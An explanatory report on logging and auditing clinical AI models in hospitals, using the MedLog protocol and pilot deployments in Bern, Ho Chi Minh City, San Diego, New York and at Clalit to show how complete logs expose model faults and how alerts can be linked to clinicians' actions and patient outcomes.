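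Even a log of every run omits patients the model never assessed. If a lost admission message leaves a patient off COMPOSER's list, the model never runs for that patient and MedLog records nothing. The hospital can find such patients by regularly comparing the log with its admissions list. This comparison would also reveal that a server had stopped running.

The recorded time of display may also be wrong. Every output message has a timestamp, but the model server may create the message when it passes the alert to the EHR. If the alert appears only when a nurse opens the chart, the timestamp could be many minutes too early. The hospital needs the EHR to send back the time the alert appeared on a screen.

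A record can also omit the recipient. Only the start message lists the user as a separate part, and for a scheduled run that user is a timer. Nobody knows at that point which nurse will open the chart, so the output message has to identify the nurse later. If an alert goes to several pagers, each delivery needs its own entry.

*CDS Hooks*, a decision-support standard from Health Level Seven (HL7), has similar gaps. It describes how an EHR can call an outside service at a set moment, such as when a doctor signs an order. The service returns its advice on a "card", which the EHR may or may not display. If the clinician accepts or overrides the advice, the EHR can send back the card's identifier, the response, the time of the response and the reason for any override. It does not send the time of display, and it sends nothing if the clinician ignores the card, partly because the clinician may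 still act on it later. If the service receives no feedback, the clinician may have ignored the card, the card may never have appeared, or the EHR may not send feedback.

Some of these gaps come from where the logging software sits. MedLog's developers suggest placing it at a gateway through which all requests to a model pass, because the hospital can then log a model without waiting for the vendor to change it. A gateway captures the model's inputs and outputs but not what the EHR did with the outputs, so a hospital still needs the alert table and the EHR audit log.

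### Copies of the inputs or pointers to them

A log can store a copy of each input or a pointer to the value's location in the EHR. Bern's records point to cells in the underlying database. Pointers take up little space and avoid creating a second store of patient data. However, someone may later correct the value in the EHR. If a potassium result of 6.8 turns out to belong to another patient and staff replace it with 4.1, an investigator who follows the pointer will find 4.1 and may conclude that the model raised an alarm over a normal result.

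The HeartSteps study tested an app that decided five times a day whether to suggest exercise. Ghosh and colleagues report that recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision, and the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody logged the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them in the database, so researchers could no longer reconstruct the decisions. The team recommends keeping the exact data the algorithm used, including any filled-in values, and storing late or corrected data separately.

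Pointers are safe if the EHR keeps every earlier value and the time of each change. ISO's *Health informatics — Audit trails for electronic health records* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 27789, assumes that it does. Similarly, in HL7's guide to the life cycle of health records, the original entry stays in place with its signature and a correction becomes a new signed entry. A hospital should test this before relying on it, for example by correcting a value for a fictional patient and trying to recover the old one. It should also check that the database the model reads keeps this history, since that database may be a copy that holds only current values.

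MedLog's developers also mention content-addressed references, which are pointers calculated from the data. If the data change, the reference no longer matches. An investigator can therefore detect the change, but needs a stored copy to recover the original value.

If a model has a few dozen inputs, it is probably better to copy them all, because the numbers take up little space. For images and long notes, a pointer to a version that nobody can overwrite makes more sense. Filled-in values always need to be copied, because they may never have existed in the EHR.

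Replay, which means running the recorded model version again on the recorded inputs, may require additional information. Some algorithms use random numbers, so Ghosh and colleagues advise storing the random seed, the starting value from which software generates them. In MiWaves and in a study of a toothbrushing app called Oralytics, the developers recalculated the model's parameters from stored data after each update and compared them with the deployment logs. A hospital could similarly replay a few alerts each week and compare the results with its records, so that it finds a missing input before an investigation depends on it.

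### How much to log and how long to keep it

A model that runs every five minutes produces 288 records per patient per day. In three months, the Bern pilot generated 223,840 records for 212 patients, or more than 1,000 per patient. MedLog's developers estimate that a whole hospital could generate between gigabytes and terabytes of logs a day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for syslog. Agents add to the volume because one request can set off many model runs and searches.

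To limit the cost, the developers suggest logging everything during a pilot and after each update. At other times, a hospital could log a sample or keep full detail only for cases that look risky. The developers warn that selecting cases by risk favors those already recognized as unusual and may miss failures that develop slowly.

Sampling is also a poor way to find missed cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model flagged 200 and missed 10 of the 50 who developed sepsis. Suppose the hospital logs all 200 flagged patients and a random tenth of the other 800. Any given missed case then has a 90% chance of having no record. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is about 35%, and an investigator who had only the log would then see no sign that the model had missed anyone.

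A better compromise is to keep a short entry for every run, with the version, time, score, threshold and alert decision, and to store the full inputs for a limited period. A 30-bed unit with a model that runs every five minutes would produce 8,640 short entries a day, which an ordinary database can handle. The hospital can keep the full inputs for longer when a patient deteriorates, whether or not there was an alert.

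The developers similarly propose keeping summaries for longer than detailed records. But faults can stay hidden for a long time. The Boston team discovered the thyroid alert's wrong drug code more than three years after the change. If a hospital had deleted its detailed records after one year, it would have had no example from when the alert still worked properly. Keeping a small random sample of complete records indefinitely would solve this at little cost, as would keeping every old version of the model and its rules.

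Logging must not slow down care, so MedLog's developers want software to write records in the background without delaying alerts. The logging software also needs its own computing resources. In the MiWaves pilot, the algorithm and the software that delivered its messages shared one machine, and memory problems eventually crashed both.

Where the network is unreliable, a device can store records itself and send them later, a technique called write-behind caching. If the device is lost or broken before it sends them, those records are lost too. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that a device overwrite its data only after confirming the upload, and that each entry include a timestamp from the device, because records may arrive hours late. The toothbrushes in the Oralytics study had no storage of their own, so a failed connection sometimes caused permanent data loss.

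MedLog's developers would let clinics with few resources start by recording only the header, model and outputs. These fields would show how often a model ran and what it produced, but not whether it had received the right data. Version 0.0.1 of the specification doesn't yet allow this, because its start message also requires the user, target and inputs.

### Privacy, tampering and trade secrets

MedLog records can contain a patient's identity, test results and the text of clinical notes, so they need the same protection as the EHR. The developers call for encryption, role-based access and a log of who reads the records. They also suggest replacing names with codes, but investigators need a way to reverse the codes to find the patient's chart.

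The developers would keep MedLog outside the legal medical record. Outputs that influence care would stay in the EHR, and the log would point to them. This would limit the patient data in the log, but investigators would need both systems to keep their contents and use matching identifiers.

Staff also have reasons to worry about privacy, because a record showing that a nurse opened a chart 24 minutes after an alert could help a hospital redesign the alert, but a manager could also use it against the nurse. MedLog's developers want clinicians to be strongly represented in the group that governs the log. Deciding in advance who may see named staff data, and for what purposes, would also help.

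Investigators need to know that nobody has altered the log. MedLog's messages are write-once, but this rule applies only to software that uses the specified interface, so an administrator with direct access to the database might still be able to change or delete entries. One common safeguard is to store with each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that the codes no longer match if someone later changes an entry. Another is to keep a copy of the log under the control of people who do not run the model.

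Vendors may resist detailed logging because the records could expose their products. A competitor with enough logged inputs and outputs could train an imitation of a vendor's model. Logs might also reveal the vendor's prompts, or let an attacker work out whether a particular person's data were used in training. The developers propose technical safeguards, contracts that forbid reverse engineering, and tags showing who owns each part of a record.

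These concerns are reasonable, but a vendor could use them to keep inputs and prompts from the hospital, which would make replay impossible. A contract can allow the hospital to use full records for safety investigations while forbidding it to train models on them. If the vendor insists on storing the records itself, the contract should set a retention period and a deadline for handing them over.

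### How MedLog fits existing standards

Hospitals have several standards for recording events, but none covers the whole chain of events behind an AI trigger. ISO 27789 covers access to health records, and its 2026 draft requires an audit trail to identify the user, the patient, the action and the time whenever someone reads, creates, updates or archives personal health information. This can help establish who had a chart open when an alert appeared. The draft excludes software updates and the detection of application faults, and ISO presumes that the audit log contains no health information beyond identifiers and links, so an audit trail could meet the standard without containing the AI's score or showing that the model had changed.

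FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has two relevant formats. AuditEvent describes something that happened, such as a program reading a chart. HL7 intends it to add to other audit logs or give common access to them, not to replace them. Provenance describes where a piece of data came from, including the people, software and sources involved. MedLog's developers suggest using FHIR formats to connect each record to the right patient, clinician and measurement.

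HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, shows how Provenance could apply to AI. It requires any data that AI produced or changed to be labeled as such. An optional Provenance entry can record the model, the prompt, the input data and the person who reviewed the result. The label alone does not show how much AI contributed or whether anyone checked its work.

Such labels help someone reading a chart but would not be enough for investigating an alert. A run that produced no data leaves nothing to label. If a doctor types an order after reading a sepsis alert, the order probably needs no label either, because the AI did not write or change it. HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026) comes closer to MedLog's purpose because it adapts AuditEvent to record the execution of an AI system. However, it is an early draft.

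W3C PROV, a general data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the origin of data using entities, activities and agents. In MedLog, the record is an entity, the run is an activity, and the AI model and its user are agents. HL7 has mapped its formats to PROV, so software can convert between them. PROV can also link one result to several sources, which would help when an AI agent bases a recommendation on both a test result and a guideline.

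OpenTelemetry is a set of open tools and formats for collecting event data from software and sending it to storage. A hospital could use it to move MedLog messages between systems, but would still have to define what a suppressed alert is and which time counts as the time of display.

A broader ISO/IEC standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out requirements and an information model for event logs in all kinds of AI systems. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft by June 2026. Because the standard is not specific to medicine, hospitals will probably still need something like MedLog to connect a run to a patient and a clinical outcome.

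### Unlogged use and gamed measures

MedLog records only the AI use that passes through a hospital's own systems. If a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient on a personal phone, MedLog does not record it, although the answer may have changed the treatment. MedLog's developers therefore warn that their records may underestimate how much AI staff use. The lack of a record does not rule out a contribution from AI, so it is worth investigators asking the people involved.

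Logged measures can also change behavior in unhelpful ways. The developers cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people are judged by it. A hospital could report fewer AI errors simply by narrowing what it logs or changing how staff document events. If managers reward quick responses to sepsis alerts, nurses may click "will notify doctor" before looking at the patient. The developers recommend deciding in advance how to analyze the records and who is accountable for the results. Any change to the logging rules should also be logged, with a date and a reason, because otherwise a drop in recorded errors could be mistaken for safer care.

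## What complete logs revealed in four deployments

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four models in use at hospitals. The models in Bern and Ho Chi Minh City monitored patients for deterioration. The other two did administrative work. A language model in San Diego filled in sepsis quality reports, and a model in New York predicted which patients would miss their appointments.

| Pilot | What the model produced | Days | Patients | Records |
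|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Risk of circulatory or respiratory failure | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Alerts for severe tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Risk of a missed appointment | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The pilots show that hospitals can produce these logs and learn from them. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026), the notice announcing the results, describes the protocol as "validated" by the pilots. But no pilot compared care with and without logging, so it is still unknown whether logging makes patients safer.

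### Bern: early alarms and old test results

The circulatory part of Bern's model, BEACON, predicts whether a patient will, in the next eight hours, have raised lactate along with either low blood pressure or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The hospital had changed its data system in 2024, so the team first tested the model on data from the new system, then ran it briefly in silent mode, on live patients but without showing staff the output. BEACON then entered a randomized trial. The MedLog records come from the trial's intervention arm, where staff received the alarms.

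Doctors and nurses said that alarms were frequent just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came within the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure (16.4%) as for those who stayed stable (17.4%), so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. The team therefore stopped sending staff any alarms from the first hour.

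This was probably a sensible change, since doctors are usually at the bedside then. However, the comparison counts anyone who developed organ failure later in the stay, even days after admission. For a patient whose circulation failed on the fifth day, a low score at admission would have been correct. A better test would look only at patients who deteriorated within eight hours of arriving, because only they could lose a useful warning. Noori and colleagues give no results from after the change.

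The log also revealed the fault mentioned earlier. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Nobody at the bedside had reported this because, as with the alerts in Boston, staff noticed extra alarms but had no reason to suspect that any were missing.

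The likely explanation is that BEACON treats a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's original version, whose inputs included both the values of each variable and how often staff measured it. Lactate was the most important variable, and the only one whose removal noticeably reduced performance. Doctors order lactate tests more often for patients who worry them, so a model trained on past records can learn that a patient without a recent test is probably fine. This is usually true, but not for patients whose decline the staff have overlooked, who need the alarm most.

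The developers had expected this problem, so they resampled their test data as if staff had measured everything at regular intervals. They found only a minor effect. But they had already excluded from training and testing every time point at which a missing lactate or blood pressure value made the patient's condition unclear, and at those points the last lactate result was likely to be old.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that predict death in intensive care. Some of the models used the values of patients' measurements and how they changed, while others also used their timing and frequency. Pike tested them on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals, after deleting the last 12 hours of measurements. This increased the models' error more than deleting the same number of measurements at random, and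 the extra error was over four times as large in the models that used timing (0.032 against 0.007 in log loss, a measure of how far predicted risks are from what happened). The deletions were artificial and the predicted outcome was different, but the result makes the explanation for Bern more plausible.

It is still unclear how much of the fall from 0.18 to 0.01 came from the age of the lactate result, because the figures come from different moments and often different patients. Someone who has gone 22 hours without a lactate test probably looks healthier in other ways, and a steady heart rate or blood pressure would also lower the score. All 8,718 records in the analysis came from 72 patients, so the group with the oldest results may contain very few people. The team could measure the effect by replaying the records with only the age of the last lactate result changed and seeing how far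 the score moves.

A hospital could show the age of the lactate result next to the score, or have the model return no score when the result is too old. COMPOSER similarly returns "indeterminate" for unfamiliar data. Retraining may also help. When Pike thinned out patients' records, timing information stopped improving the predictions, but retraining the models on equally thin records restored the benefit.

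### How many lactate tests followed because of an alarm

The Bern team also checked whether alarms changed what doctors did. Within four hours of a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% at alarm-free comparison times drawn from the same patients.

Of every 100 alarms, 74 were followed by a lactate test, but about 60 would have been followed by one anyway. Only 14 tests were extra, about 19% of those that followed an alarm. If a hospital counted every lactate test within four hours of an alarm as a response to BEACON, it would overstate the model's influence about fivefold.

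Even 14 may be an overestimate, because BEACON sounds an alarm when a patient seems to be getting worse, and a doctor may order a test after noticing the same decline. The comparison times were within 72 hours of the alarm, but patients were probably more stable then. After adjusting for the time since the last test, Noori and colleagues found that the testing rate after an alarm was 1.84 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). That adjustment doesn't account for what doctors could see at the bedside, and they acknowledge that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests.

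A fairer comparison would use patients with equally high scores whose doctors received no alarm. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* describes a control group that receives standard care without BEACON. But the MedLog pilot covered only the intervention arm, so its records contain no such patients.

If BEACON treats a new lactate result as a sign of concern, a test that a doctor orders because of one alarm could also raise the next score, even if the result is normal.

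The team also used the log to compare groups of patients. For circulatory failure, the AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or over. The team also tracked the gap between the sexes in 18-day periods. In early February 2026, the gap in circulatory predictions reached 0.311, enough to cross the warning limit on a CUSUM chart, which adds up deviations over time. The total then fell. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, or about 11 per period, so a few unusual cases could have produced the jump.

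### Ho Chi Minh City: alerts without the quiet periods

At the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, patients with tetanus wore a finger sensor that recorded their pulse. Tetanus causes muscle spasms, and in its most severe form, grade 4, it also disrupts heart rate and blood pressure. A model on a laptop used the pulse signal to estimate the probability that a patient had grade 4 tetanus, and raised an alert when that probability passed 50%.

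Alerts became more frequent as patients got worse, but they stayed frequent while patients were recovering, probably because the training data included few examples of a recovering patient's pulse. Over 70% of the training patients came from studies that recorded only the first five days in hospital, and recovery from tetanus can take weeks or months.

The model also gave higher probabilities at night, when 39.8% of alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and treatment disturb the signal during the day. The share of these high-probability alerts was lower at weekends (13.2%) than on weekdays (21.4%), which seems to count against that explanation because routine care is often lighter at weekends. There were only 15 patients, so one or two severe cases could account for either pattern.

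Together, the percentages imply that at most about 27% of alerts came at night, although night covered half of each day. The model may have given lower scores at night, or the patients may have worn the sensor less. A log of every run would show which, but this one left out every score below 50%. Without those scores, nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity either.

Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for patients with grade 4 tetanus than for those with milder disease. An alert counted as ignored if nobody interacted with it on screen. The difference could be due to alert fatigue, but an alert is also less useful when clinicians can already see that the patient is severely ill. When clinicians commented on alerts for the sickest patients, they judged more of them to reflect true severity.

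These responses don't show how the treating staff would have behaved. The alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't involved in the patient's care, so ignoring one had no direct effect on treatment. The analysis also left out nearly all night alerts because it covered only those between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m., when study clinicians were available.

One advantage of this arrangement was that the staff treating the patients didn't know about the alerts, so an alert could not lead them to prevent the decline it predicted. The team could compare the alerts with the times when the staff recorded a change in severity.

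The team re-examined one patient's pulse recordings. Five alerts that a clinician had dismissed or marked as uncertain came less than six hours before staff recorded grade 4. During these alerts, the heart rate was about 137 beats a minute and the pulse wave was similar in shape to the wave in eight alerts the clinician had confirmed. The heart rate was about 126 during 20 alerts that the team counted as false because they were further from the change. The clinician may therefore have rejected some correct warnings.

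But a model that often raises alerts will raise some of them shortly before a decline by chance. Staff may also have recorded grade 4 some time after the patient reached it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that claiming a model recognized a change before clinicians did requires evidence of both when the patient's condition changed and when clinicians recognized it. The Vietnamese log contains the pulse signal, which could help establish when a patient's condition changed, but someone would have to read the signal without knowing when the alerts occurred.

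### San Diego: seven answers to the same question

The San Diego model reads patients' notes and answers questions for a US sepsis quality measure called SEP-1. Of the 60 patients in the pilot, 48 required the language model, which answered up to 17 questions for each. Because the log kept all seven answers from each run, the team could measure how often they matched.

They did this by comparing the answers in pairs. Seven answers form 21 pairs. If six are "yes" and one is "no", 15 of the pairs match, or 71%. A four-to-three vote gives 9 matching pairs, or 43%. The 95.4% agreement mentioned earlier is the average of these percentages across all patients and questions. All seven answers matched in 83.6% of patient-question combinations.

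Agreement was highest for facts that a note usually states outright, such as pregnancy (100%) or refusal of treatment (98.9%). It was lower when the model had to interpret the text, such as to decide whether the patient had an infection (86.4%). Agreement was also lower on whether a patient had already left the hospital (90.0%), which can be hard to tell from a note about a transfer to another ward or a trip for a procedure. For that question, at least one answer differed from the others in 36.6% of patients.

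A model that misreads a note in the same way seven times still scores 100% for agreement, so the score does not measure accuracy. The pilot did not compare the model's answers with those of human reviewers. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial that did. Experts agreed with the system's overall verdict in 92% of 301 cases, which leaves about 24 in dispute.

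That figure doesn't apply directly to the pilot. In the trial, the system used the majority of three answers instead of seven, and the experts judged whether care had met the whole measure, so an error on one question wouldn't necessarily have changed the verdict. The experts also belonged to the study team and knew the system's verdict when they checked it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

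The logged answers could still help reviewers decide which cases to check. A hospital could have a person review every case with a split vote. It would also need to check some unanimous answers, because it would otherwise miss errors that were repeated in every answer.

### New York: missed appointments

Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses a model from Epic to estimate how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. Staff may respond by calling the patient or booking a second patient into the same slot. The pilot ran from May to December 2025.

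The AUROC was 0.646, which is weak, since guessing would give 0.5. The pilot was large enough that this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The log also showed errors that an average would hide. Between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., patients missed 58.5% of appointments, but the model predicted 31.7%. At other times, it overestimated the rate by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points. Evening appointments made up only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records, so their 26.8-point error shifted the overall average by only about 0.02 points.

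Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening clinic appointments, compared with 5.9% at other times. Noori and colleagues think the model had learned mostly from daytime patients. Alternatively, some evening entries may not have been real appointments, or clinics may have failed to record who attended. A missed rate of 58.5% is high enough that someone should check a sample by hand before retraining the model.

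The model also overestimated the added risk when staff changed a booking. Its average predicted risk was 10.2 points higher for changed appointments, but the actual rate of missed appointments was only 3.8 points higher. Where staff had made a reminder call, predicted risk was 5.1 points lower and the actual rate was 4.3 points lower. This doesn't prove that calls work, because staff chose whom to call. If a call does persuade a high-risk patient to come, an accurate prediction will look wrong.

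Severe weather reduced the model's accuracy. During heat waves, thunderstorms, floods and winter storms, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.46 percentage points from the usual 18.8%. The largest drop in AUROC during these events was 0.084, to about 0.56. The model's 22 inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history, and include nothing about upcoming weather.

### A changed laboratory kit at Clalit

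A much simpler form of monitoring exposed a problem at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Clalit uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk more often. The model has 48 inputs, including each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood.

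In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in LDH values. Staff traced it to a new test kit that the organization had switched to in March. The change spread slowly because the model uses each patient's last available result, which stayed the same until their next test.

Clalit then calculated the risks with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. These effects are small, and Noori and colleagues don't report whether any patient would have had a different follow-up schedule. A similar change in a more important input, such as lactate in Bern, could have caused much more harm.

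### Which findings needed detailed logs

Many of these discoveries did not require a record of every model run. In New York, for example, the EHR already stored the model's prediction with each appointment. If it kept the last prediction made before the visit, staff did not need MedLog to compare that prediction with attendance. At Clalit, a regular summary of each input was enough, and a message from the laboratory about the new kit would have been quicker.

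| Finding | Simplest record that could have shown it |
|---|---|
| Many alarms just after admission in Bern | Alert times and admission times |
| More lactate tests after alarms | Alert times and laboratory records |
| Low risk scores when lactate results were old | Every score, with the time of each measurement |
| Lower accuracy for women in Bern | Every score and the patient's outcome |
| More confident tetanus alerts at night | Each alert's time and probability |
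| Dismissed alerts that resembled confirmed ones | Alerts, responses and the original pulse signal |
| Disagreement between repeated answers in San Diego | Every answer, including those outvoted |
| Evening errors in New York | One prediction per appointment and attendance |
| More missed appointments in severe weather | Attendance and weather records |
| Lower AUROC in severe weather | One prediction per appointment, attendance and weather records |
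| New laboratory kit at Clalit | A regular summary of each input |

The fault with old lactate results was the most dangerous of these findings and required the most detail to find. The team could not have found it from alert records, because the scores were too low to trigger an alarm. They also had to work out how old each lactate result was at the time of each prediction, which requires accurate sampling times. In the hospital's older data, Hyland and colleagues found errors in the recorded times for 8% of admissions, including samples entered under the wrong month or year.

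## Linking a trigger to clinical actions and outcomes in the health record

Accurate times are also essential for outcome linkage, which connects an event record to the clinical actions and patient outcomes that followed. Without this link, a hospital cannot tell whether anyone acted on an alert or whether the prediction came true. *AI Monitoring*, which reports the views of health care leaders convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, calls the work resource-intensive and notes that most organizations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

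### Joining the records

An analyst starts with the alert's patient, encounter (a single visit or hospital stay) and time, then looks for orders, doses and results with the same patient and encounter identifiers. Matching on the encounter prevents an antibiotic given during a later admission from being linked to this alert. The analyst must then decide how long after the trigger an action can still count as a response (the attribution window), which actions count, and what counts as the outcome.

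Stanford's DEPLOYR automates the last step. Corbin and colleagues explain that each model has a small program that runs on a schedule and looks up outcomes once they can be known. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, the program takes the patient's identifier and discharge time from the stored prediction and checks whether the patient was readmitted in that period.

Hospitals use very different time windows to link an alert to a clinical action. In CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, a doctor describes counting the sepsis alerts that staff respond to within 30 minutes, and says the share is "probably" 50% to 60%. A short window misses slow responses, while a long one includes actions that would have happened anyway, like most of the lactate tests that followed alarms in Bern.

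The response rate depends just as much on what counts as an action. Amroze and colleagues studied medication alerts about older patients who had just left the hospital. Primary care doctors looked at the patient's record within five minutes of opening 34% of the alerts. By the end of the next day, they had taken some action in the record after 67% of alerts, but a medication-related action after only 19%, even though viewing the medication list counted as one. A hospital could therefore report a response rate of 19%, 34% or 67% for largely the same alerts.

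The study's figures also suggest that the broadest measure mostly captured routine work. When someone else opened the alert, the doctor it was addressed to still did something in the record 58% of the time, compared with 70% when the doctor opened it. For medication actions, the figures were 10% and 22%, a much larger relative difference. Some colleagues may have passed the message on, but doctors also have many other reasons to open the record of a patient who has just come home. An earlier trial had found that the alerts neither increased office visits nor reduced readmissions.

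### How the choice of timestamp changes the result

In a hypothetical case, a sepsis model calculates a high score at 02:05, and the EHR files it at 02:09. A doctor who has examined the patient orders antibiotics at 02:20. A nurse opens the chart at 02:40 and is the first person to see the alert. Another nurse gives the first dose at 02:50. The hospital counts antibiotics within 60 minutes of an alert as a response, so it would count these.

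| Start of the window | Antibiotic order at 02:20 | First dose at 02:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score calculated, 02:05 | 15 minutes later: counts | 45 minutes later: counts |
| Score filed, 02:09 | 11 minutes later: counts | 41 minutes later: counts |
| Alert displayed, 02:40 | 20 minutes earlier: does not count | 10 minutes later: counts |

Five of the six combinations credit the alert for the antibiotics, although the doctor ordered them before anyone had seen it. A shorter window would not solve the problem. With a 10-minute window, only the combination from display to first dose still credits the alert, and the doctor ordered that dose before the display.

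To judge whether the alert influenced the doctor, the hospital should compare the display time with the order time. The calculation time shows how early the model identified the patient. In this case, the model identified the patient 15 minutes before the doctor acted, so the prediction was useful in principle, but the alert appeared too late to influence the order.

The filing time matters because the doctor could have seen the score elsewhere from 02:09, for example in a column of a patient list. The EHR audit log would show whether the doctor opened such a list before 02:20. If so, the score may have influenced what the doctor did, and the investigator would have to ask the doctor whether it did.

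### What audit logs can show

In *Using electronic health record audit log data for research*, Kannampallil and Adler-Milstein (2022) point out that audit logs let researchers measure clinical work on a large scale without disturbing it.

The logged times can be quite accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared audit log times with observers' timings of the steps in 101 clinic visits. The average differences for check-in, logging in and logging off were about a minute or less. Individual visits varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes for the doctor's login. An error of that size hardly matters with a 60-minute window but could change some results with a 5-minute one. The comparison covered only simple computer actions, so it doesn't show that a log can reveal what someone read.

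A single audit log entry is often hard to interpret without the entries around it. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) describes an emergency physician who opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The entry is part of the physician's work session, the patient's evaluation, the team's activity and the stroke protocol. It could reflect an ordinary review or a gap in coordination, depending partly on which colleagues had already opened the chart. An analyst should therefore extract the entries of everyone who used the chart around the time of an alert, not only those of the person who received it.

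Eberhard and colleagues also propose training a general AI model on raw audit logs, so that hospitals could reuse it for many tasks. They expect it to help most with questions that involve several people or processes, such as why coordination failed, but they have not yet tested this.

Results from different hospitals are hard to compare. Of the 102 studies in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, 40 used measures supplied by the EHR vendor and 61 used measures the researchers built themselves. In *Guidance for reporting analyses of metadata on electronic health record use*, Rule, Kannampallil and colleagues warn that differences in recording, analysis and description make studies hard to replicate or combine. *Using electronic health record audit log data for research* calls for measures that researchers have validated, standardized across sites and linked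 to patient outcomes.

### Records that do not match

**Separate systems.** The alert, the order and the outcome may be in products from different vendors that share no identifier. The medical group that Amroze and colleagues studied used a different EHR from the hospital that admitted its patients. The hospital sent the group discharge dates, but the group's logs could not show what doctors did in the hospital's system. The best remedy is to include an identifier like MedLog's run identifier in the page, the display, the response and any order. Where vendors don't support this, analysts have to match records by patient and time, and should report how many alerts matched no record or more than one.

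Clocks on medical devices can disagree because some synchronize automatically while staff set others. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* cites an investigation of more than 1,700 clocks and 1,300 medical devices in four hospitals that found widespread inaccurate timekeeping. In the antibiotics example, if the model server's clock were 16 minutes fast, it would record the calculation at 02:21, and the calculation would appear to be a response to the doctor's order.

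Hospitals can synchronize their systems with a common time server and store times in Coordinated Universal Time, which avoids a repeated hour when clocks go back in autumn. For older data, analysts can look for impossible sequences, such as an alert displayed before the model calculated it. They can also estimate the difference between two systems' clocks from events that both recorded.

Some data in the health record are entered or corrected later. If a nurse enters a 02:00 blood pressure at 03:00, an analyst who sorts the data by time of measurement would wrongly conclude that the model had it at 02:05. *EHR2Trace* (2026) describes software that converts records from different sources into a common format while preserving their origin and timing. In one experiment, explicit rules about when each piece of data became available exposed inflated estimates of model performance. The software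 also caught all 28 faults that its developers had planted, although real data may contain other kinds of faults.

Past states of the EHR can be hard to recover too. Amroze and colleagues wanted to know how many messages were in each doctor's inbox when an alert arrived, but the system had kept no copies of past inboxes. They had to collect a year of messages and remove those the doctor had already dealt with. Storing that number with each alert would have been much easier.

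### What people saw, said and did

When doctors in this study opened an alert but did not go on to the patient's record, the alert stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. That is long enough to read a short message, so a doctor may have read it and decided that nothing was needed, or may have been distracted. Doctors went straight to the record after 28% of alerts that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test, and 55% of those that recommended a medication change, though there were only 31 of the last kind. A hospital can log how long an alert was on screen and what the person opened next, but someone has to ask people to find out whether they read and understood it.

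**Teams and shared workstations.** Noori and colleagues note that it is easier to link an AI output to one clinician in outpatient care than on a hospital ward, where a team shares the work. Counting only the recipient's actions misses colleagues' responses, but counting everyone's includes actions by people who didn't know about the alert, like the doctor in the antibiotics example. The log can also record the wrong person on a shared computer, because a nurse may read an alert while a colleague is still logged in. Fast badge logins and automatic logouts make this less likely, and investigators can check the logged workstation against the staff schedule.

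An order that follows a phone call about an alert has no link to the alert in the health record. Phone and messaging systems may show that a call took place, but usually not what it was about. The order screen could include an optional box for "prompted by an alert". Staff will often leave it empty, so the hospital should treat an empty box as missing information, not as a "no".

The reasons staff select when dismissing alerts may be inaccurate. In the cancer clinics described earlier, staff confirmed screening patients for smoking far more often than the results appeared in the chart. Staff in a hurry may likewise choose whichever reason closes an alert fastest. A hospital can check a sample of dismissals for each reason against the patients' charts. If many patients whose alerts were dismissed as "already treated" had received no treatment, that reason is unreliable. The hospital can also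 change the order of the options. If the most popular answer changes as a result, staff are probably choosing by position.

When a model sends repeated alerts, the response rate depends on how the hospital counts them. Suppose a model sends an alert every 15 minutes while a patient's score stays high, and a doctor orders a blood culture five minutes after the eighth alert. With a 30-minute window, only the last two alerts count as answered, a response rate of 25%. If the hospital groups all eight into one episode, the rate is 100%, but the response took almost two hours. Reporting the rate per episode together with the delay describes the response more fairly.

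Doctors can also have to divide their attention among many alerts. About a quarter of the alerts in the study by Amroze and colleagues reached an inbox that already held more than 157 notifications. If a doctor sees a sepsis alert and a kidney alert before ordering a blood test, a hospital that evaluates each alert separately will count the same test twice, so it is better to list every alert the doctor saw before the order.

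### Outcomes after discharge or elsewhere

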